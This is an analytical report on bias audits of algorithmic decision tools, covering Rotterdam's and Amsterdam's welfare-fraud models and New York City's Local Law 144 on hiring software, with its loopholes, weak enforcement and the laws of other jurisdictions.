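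About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used a model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to choose which of them to investigate for breaking the rules. The model scored each person using 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. Each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents, but investigators searched the homes of others, and people could lose their benefits over small errors.

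Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years trying to get the model. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues write in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that they contacted dozens of cities and only Rotterdam gave them this much access. The city handed over the code and later the finished model, but withheld the training data to protect people's privacy. It sent charts summarising the data instead, and accidentally left the individual records, without names, in the file that produced the charts.

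Because the journalists had the model itself, they could run a paired test on thousands of records at once. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. They also compared the scores of the real men and women. The first method isolates the effect of gender, while the second also includes the effects of other differences between the men and women in the data.

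Parents were about 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the data overall. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the share of high scorers rose by a factor of only 1.09. Comparing the two figures shows that most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to have.

Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high score. People with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to get one as fluent speakers, and language is a rough proxy for ethnicity. Young people also scored higher. Giving everyone the traits of a migrant mother produced more than five times as many high scores as giving everyone the traits of a single Dutch man. The journalists built these two profiles from traits they already knew would raise or lower the score, so the gap reflects how much those traits can add up, not a typical difference between residents.

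The journalists did not know which people had broken the rules, so they could not calculate error rates or rule out that some groups scored higher because they broke the rules more often. But the model performed poorly for everyone. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21% of cases, and the city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random, so around two-thirds of the people it selected had probably done nothing wrong.

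The training data probably contributed to the problem. People under 27 made up about 7% of the city's welfare recipients but only 0.4% of the training data, or 52 people. Yet age influenced the scores more than any other trait, so the model scored young people partly on the basis of those few examples.

Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, before the journalists had obtained it, so their audit cannot have caused the decision. Government-backed auditors had already warned that some of the data could lead to biased results and that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them, according to an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city said its own tests had found bias, which it could not remove despite changing the model's inputs four times. The model's code contained a check for whether groups such as women were overrepresented among high scorers,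 but staff had not used it.

The city accepted the journalists' findings and agreed that language skills were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It was designing a replacement but declined to share the details.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a model that would detect welfare fraud without discriminating. The model, Smart Check, helped staff decide which new applications to investigate, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. It used 15 factors and left out sensitive ones such as nationality. The city consulted outsiders and tested for bias before trying the model on real applications.

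Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data from the pilot through a public records request, as the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports. The first version had unfairly flagged migrants and men. The city then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. In the pilot, the revised model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*.

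It is unclear why this happened, but an invented example shows one way it can. Suppose 400 migrants and 600 Dutch nationals apply, with equal numbers of men and women, and the city investigates the 100 highest-scoring applications. At first, the model relies heavily on gaps in an applicant's address history, which are most common among migrant men. When the city reduces that factor's influence, the model relies more on irregular part-time earnings, which are most common among Dutch women.

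| Share investigated | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Migrants | 16% | 9% |
| Dutch nationals | 6% | 11% |
| Men | 12% | 8% |
| Women | 8% | 12% |

The city still investigates 100 people, so if it investigates fewer people from one group, it must investigate more from others. A developer who rechecked only the results for migrants would miss this increase and call the correction a success. After any correction, the auditor should therefore recalculate the results for every group on the original list, including intersectional groups.

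Amsterdam abandoned the model after the pilot, and the Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as its end date. The city had spent a great deal of money and time on a tool it never fully introduced, but the pilot served its purpose by showing how the revised model treated new applicants, which testing on past cases had not revealed.

### Why some audits led to changes

In each case, the auditors had unusually good access or found a way to work without it. The health-care researchers got records from a customer of the vendor, and the Dutch journalists used public records laws. The researchers who audited Facebook had only advertising accounts, so they could measure the skew and the cost of the remedy but could not see the bids. Internal data made the health-care audit more useful to the vendor, because the researchers could trace the bias to the prediction target and test a replacement.

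Having a specific remedy available also helped. The vendor could change what its algorithm predicted, and Twitter could show the whole photo. But ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which measure of fairness mattered for COMPAS, so they did not agree on what, if anything, needed fixing.

The role of outside pressure is harder to judge. The health-care vendor cooperated before the audit was public, whereas Twitter acted after widespread complaints. Facebook offers the best comparison because Meta voluntarily extended its system to employment and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair advertisement under those labels too. Black users accounted for 55% to 60% of the views, compared with 60% to 65% without the system and 43% to 44% under the housing label. This was one advertisement shown to three audiences, but it suggests that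 Meta did considerably more where a court could enforce a target.

Meta did not include education advertisements in the system, although an earlier audit had found signs of racial bias in how Facebook delivered advertisements for universities. When Imana and colleagues ran two university advertisements normally, the racial variance was above 10% in all six tests. When they labelled the same advertisements as housing, so that the system applied to them, the variance fell below 10% every time.

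## Audits required by law: hiring tools in New York City and rules elsewhere

Meta reduced the skew in its advertising most where a court could enforce a target. New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, is weaker. It requires employers to have certain tools audited and to publish the results, but it doesn't require them to change anything, however bad the results are. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

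### Which tools count

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool". NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the agency that enforces the law, defines the term in two parts. The software must use machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to produce a simple output about a person, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The employer must also rely on that output heavily, in one of three ways:

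- it is the only factor in the decision
- it has more weight than any other factor
- it overrules a conclusion that people or other evidence had reached.

The second part gives employers a great deal of room to avoid an audit. If a company weights a résumé scorer's score at 34% and two other ratings at 33% each, it needs an audit. A second company using the same scorer could weight the score at 33% and one of the ratings at 34% and not need one, even though the two companies would choose almost the same people.

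The law covers screening at any stage of hiring for jobs based at least part-time in a New York City office and for remote jobs attached to one. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a particular job.

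### What the employer has to do

The employer's duties run in this order:

1. Get an audit from an independent auditor no more than a year before using the tool, and renew it every year. The auditor may not have helped to make, sell or use the tool, and may not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The vendor may commission the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure that it happened.
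2. Have the auditor calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.
3. Post a summary on the employment section of the company's website. It must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their rates and ratios, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The summary must stay up for six months after the tool's last use.
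4. Tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, including which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process or a disability accommodation, if one is available.

The rule doesn't require employers to offer applicants a different process, and employers can meet the last duty with a general notice on their careers page, even if it doesn't mention the job in question.

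The department also forbids auditors to infer race or sex, so they can't use surnames and addresses to fill gaps in the data. As a result, people who did not answer the question are left out of the calculation.

### The 2% exclusion and the missing pass mark

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. Two examples in the city's rule show that a percentage is a poor threshold for leaving groups out.

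| Group in the city's examples | People | Share of the data | Impact ratio | May the auditor omit the ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 of 2,571 | 0.7% | 0.789 | Yes |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men | 4 of 168 | 2.4% | 1.00 | No |

The women in the top row have the only impact ratio below 0.8 in the example, and an auditor may omit it. The small size of the group calls for caution, since the tool selected seven of the 17 women and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But that concern applies even more strongly to the four men, whose ratio the auditor must publish. An auditor with records of a million applicants could also omit a group of 19,000, which is large enough for a very precise ratio. The rule would make more sense if it set a minimum number of people rather than a minimum share.

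Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often used the exclusion for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In the city's example with 168 applicants, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, and the law would still allow the employer to use the tool. The department states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles claims under the city's discrimination law. Local Law 144 works only if publishing the results leads somebody to act, for example an applicant who goes elsewhere or an employer who wants to avoid embarrassment.

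### Few audits, and why silence proves little

Wright and colleagues tested that idea about five months after enforcement began. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants for 13 (about 3%).

The researchers explain that an outsider who finds no audit from an employer cannot tell whether it broke the law, so the results do not show that 95% of employers did. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool lacks the weight in decisions that the rule requires. It may be waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the report where the students could not find it. It may never have heard of the law. Or it may have read the audit and chosen to keep it private, which would be a breach. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

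Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500. It is unclear whether the law counts violations by tool, job posting or applicant. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than these penalties, and a published ratio below 0.8 could give a claimant initial evidence. No federal agency has promised to protect employers from liability for what they publish under a local law.

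Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audit reports between July 2023 and November 2024. They collected 44 from 31 organisations, covering 116 separate audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report, although an industry study found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. The gap is a reason to suspect evasion, but it doesn't measure how much occurs, because much of that software may fall outside the law.

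Reports did not always stay online. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new year's at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 were followed by one for 2024. The other employers may have stopped using the tool, moved the page or ignored the yearly deadline.

The researchers recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. People would then no longer have to search careers pages for audits, but registration would not identify employers that had decided their tools were exempt. To identify them, the city could require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Anyone could then see which employers had broken the rule by filing neither.

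### What the published audits contain

The two studies' results seem to conflict. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the impact ratios Wright's team collected were above 0.8, but that 53% of the audits in their own larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8.

Half the audits can contain a failure even when 96% of all ratios pass, because each audit reports many ratios. Two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations make 23. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would have at least one failure. The ratios in an audit are not really independent, but the calculation shows how the same reports can produce both figures. The 96% figure makes the tools sound fairer than the other does, so a reader should not judge them by either figure alone.

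All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. The researchers also treated each set of comparisons in an audit separately. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern. The rule does not require a significance test, so some of these low ratios probably reflect chance in small groups.

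By definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison group. An auditor who ignores a small group with a very high rate will divide by a lower rate and report higher ratios for everyone else, so two auditors could publish different ratios from the same records.

The researchers could not find the date the tool was first used, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits, and could not tell which jobs the tool had screened for in 62%. Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants, so many of the ratios are uncertain.

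### Audits of invented scores

The rule normally requires "historical data", meaning records of how the tool assessed real people. The auditor may use test data instead if there are too few records for a "statistically significant bias audit", a phrase the department has not defined. The department's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used historical data, and the rest were unclear about which they used.

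Invented applicants can be good test data, as in a paired test, if the real tool scores them. But in some of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read, the auditor had also invented the scores, using a standard Python function that generates random numbers. Other test data gave every group the same selection rate.

An audit cannot find bias in a hiring tool if it uses random scores instead of the tool's own. If a program assigns everyone a random number, about half of every large group will score above the median, and the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the tool treats real applicants. It is unclear whether this breaks the rule if the summary discloses how the scores were made. The city could prevent this by adding one sentence that requires every score in an audit to come from the tool itself.

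### Why one employer's results disappear

An auditor may combine records from every employer that uses a tool. Each employer may then post the combined result if it contributed some records or has never used the tool before. Pooling helps a small employer that has too few applicants for a separate test, but the combined result doesn't show how the tool performed for that employer alone.

Here is an invented example. A vendor pools records of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and one employer contributed 100 of each.

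| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| All the other employers | 4,940 of 9,900 | 4,770 of 9,900 | 0.97 |
| The pooled result it may post | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 |

The employer selects women at half the rate of men, a ratio of 0.50, but its website shows a ratio of 0.96, calculated from the pooled data of multiple employers. The employer's own records lowered the pooled ratio by less than 0.01. Readers cannot work out the 0.50 ratio from the published summary because it does not have to give each employer's share of the data.

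The employers in a pool can be hiring for different kinds of jobs or using different cut-off scores, so the pooled ratio may not describe any real decision. A company whose own three years of records are enough for an audit may still use the pool if it contributes those records, so it can compare the two results and post the better one.

Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical numbers on different companies' websites, a sign of pooling. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to include results from the same analyses. The researchers could not establish whether pooling was the cause. Pooling would be lawful, but an applicant to JetBlue would reasonably assume that a bias audit on JetBlue's website described JetBlue's hiring.

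### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office checks on public agencies, published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tried to file some through 311, the city's general helpline. 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Real complaints were extremely rare, and the department had not looked into why.

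The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same audits, involving the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or the help available from the city's technology office.

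These 17 possible breaches are unproven, and some companies may account for more than one, so they don't show that half the companies broke the law. The sample probably makes employers in general look more compliant than they are, because it came from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The lists left out any employer that should have published an audit and didn't.

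The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because applicants cannot know how much weight an employer gives to a score, and those who suspected a problem would have had trouble getting a complaint through to the city.

The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, track the yearly deadline, consult the technology office, and interview companies or ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the possible breaches the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement to follow, but their firm, DCI, sells Local Law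 144 audits and would gain from it. Gerchick and colleagues traced all the duplicated results in their collection to DCI's audits.

### What changed in 2026

Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm counts algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. Levine emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws in a speech described in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

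New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

None of these steps penalizes a missing audit or changes the 2% exclusion, the pooling rule or the lack of standards for test data. When Gerchick and colleagues published in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. More staff will make little difference if the department still waits for complaints, so the most useful sign of change would be a decision to look for employers that have posted nothing.

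### Rules elsewhere

Few other governments have adopted New York City's requirement to publish results for each group. Most regulate how employers use a tool or how developers build it.

| Place | Main duty for hiring tools | Published results for each group? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly independent audit, notice to applicants | Yes | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California | No discriminatory use, four years of records | No | October 2025 |
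| Illinois | No discriminatory use, notice | No | January 2026 |
| Colorado | Notice, explanation and human review | No | January 2027 |
| European Union | Representative data, checks for bias | No | December 2027 |

Illinois's amended Human Rights Act prohibits employers from using AI in a discriminatory way and requires them to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer can violate the Act because of its tool's effect on applicants, but does not have to measure that effect. New York City's Local Law 144 does require employers to measure it, but they can comply even if the result is very bad.

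California's rules encourage employers to test their hiring tools for bias but do not require it. In a discrimination case, evidence of testing can help the employer's defence, and a lack of evidence can hurt it. The quality of the test also matters, so an audit of random scores should count for little. The state's regulators were increasing their scrutiny of hiring tools by July, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

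Colorado passed an act in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law that requires telling people when a system influences an important decision and letting them challenge the outcome.

The EU's AI Act treats most software for screening job applicants as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such a system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" of the people it will be used on, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed them for hiring tools until December 2, 2027. A system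 already on the market by then will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

Article 10 covers data quality, which Local Law 144 neglects. But it does not specify how many people from each group a test set needs or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. A provider could therefore call a test set representative even if it included too few people from a small group to draw any conclusions about them. Providers of hiring tools will mostly check their own compliance and will not have to publish results for each group.

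### The federal retreat

The US government has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the EEOC's repeal of its selection guidelines in December took the policy further. Applicants who sue on their own will get less government help obtaining evidence.

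As a result, a New York City employer that publishes a low ratio now has less reason to fear a federal investigation, which removes part of the motive for not publishing that Wright and colleagues described. But the change also removes one of the few bodies that might have acted on the ratio, leaving private lawsuits and the city and state agencies.

The retreat could also cause a problem with the wording of the city's rule. The rule takes its racial and sex categories from the form employers used to report their workforce to the EEOC, and it describes its calculations as consistent with the federal guidelines. The commission has now voted to end both the form and the guidelines. Auditors can keep using the old categories, but an employer contesting a penalty might argue that the rule's definition no longer refers to anything. The city could prevent this by writing the categories into its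 own rule.

### False assurance or useful records

Critics argue that weak compulsory audits can be worse than none, because people trust a tool more when it has met a legal requirement. Some evidence supports part of this argument. When enforcement began, journalists reported that companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias, which the law has never required. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had declared a failure. Another audit report used only test data and marked every result green.

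No study has measured whether applicants or employers believe these labels. Applicants may rarely see them, since the researchers had to look hard to find them. Employers choosing between vendors are more likely to be misled, because they may take a "passed" label as a reason not to check the tool on their own applicants.

One counterargument is that even a bad audit leaves a record. Almost everything known about the law's failures comes from documents it forced companies to publish. Researchers could identify the random scores because the summaries described the data, and they noticed the duplicated results because several companies had posted them. The Comptroller then used the researchers' lists as a sample to check. Gerchick and colleagues have released their data and code, so others can extend the collection without repeating the extraction.

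So far, however, readers can use these records to identify a poor audit but rarely to tell whether a particular employer's tool disadvantages anyone, because the data are pooled and some are missing. The job-by-job gaps at pymetrics were found in records that the company chose to share. No New York City employer has to publish such records.

On balance, the records seem worth keeping, because the city could reduce the false assurance without giving them up. The simplest step would be to forbid published summaries from including verdicts such as "passed". Gerchick and colleagues would instead have auditors reach a verdict under published guidelines, so that ordinary readers can understand the outcome. A verdict would help someone faced with 23 ratios, but one based on the four-fifths rule would encourage vendors to aim only for 0.8. Poor data would also make it unreliable.

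Better data would be more useful to readers and regulators. The researchers recommend a central public archive, a standard machine-readable format, permanent copies of old audits, and rates calculated at the cut-offs employers actually use. If the city also required separate counts for each employer and each type of job, with small numbers grouped to protect privacy, the employer in the pooling example would have to publish its figure of 0.50.
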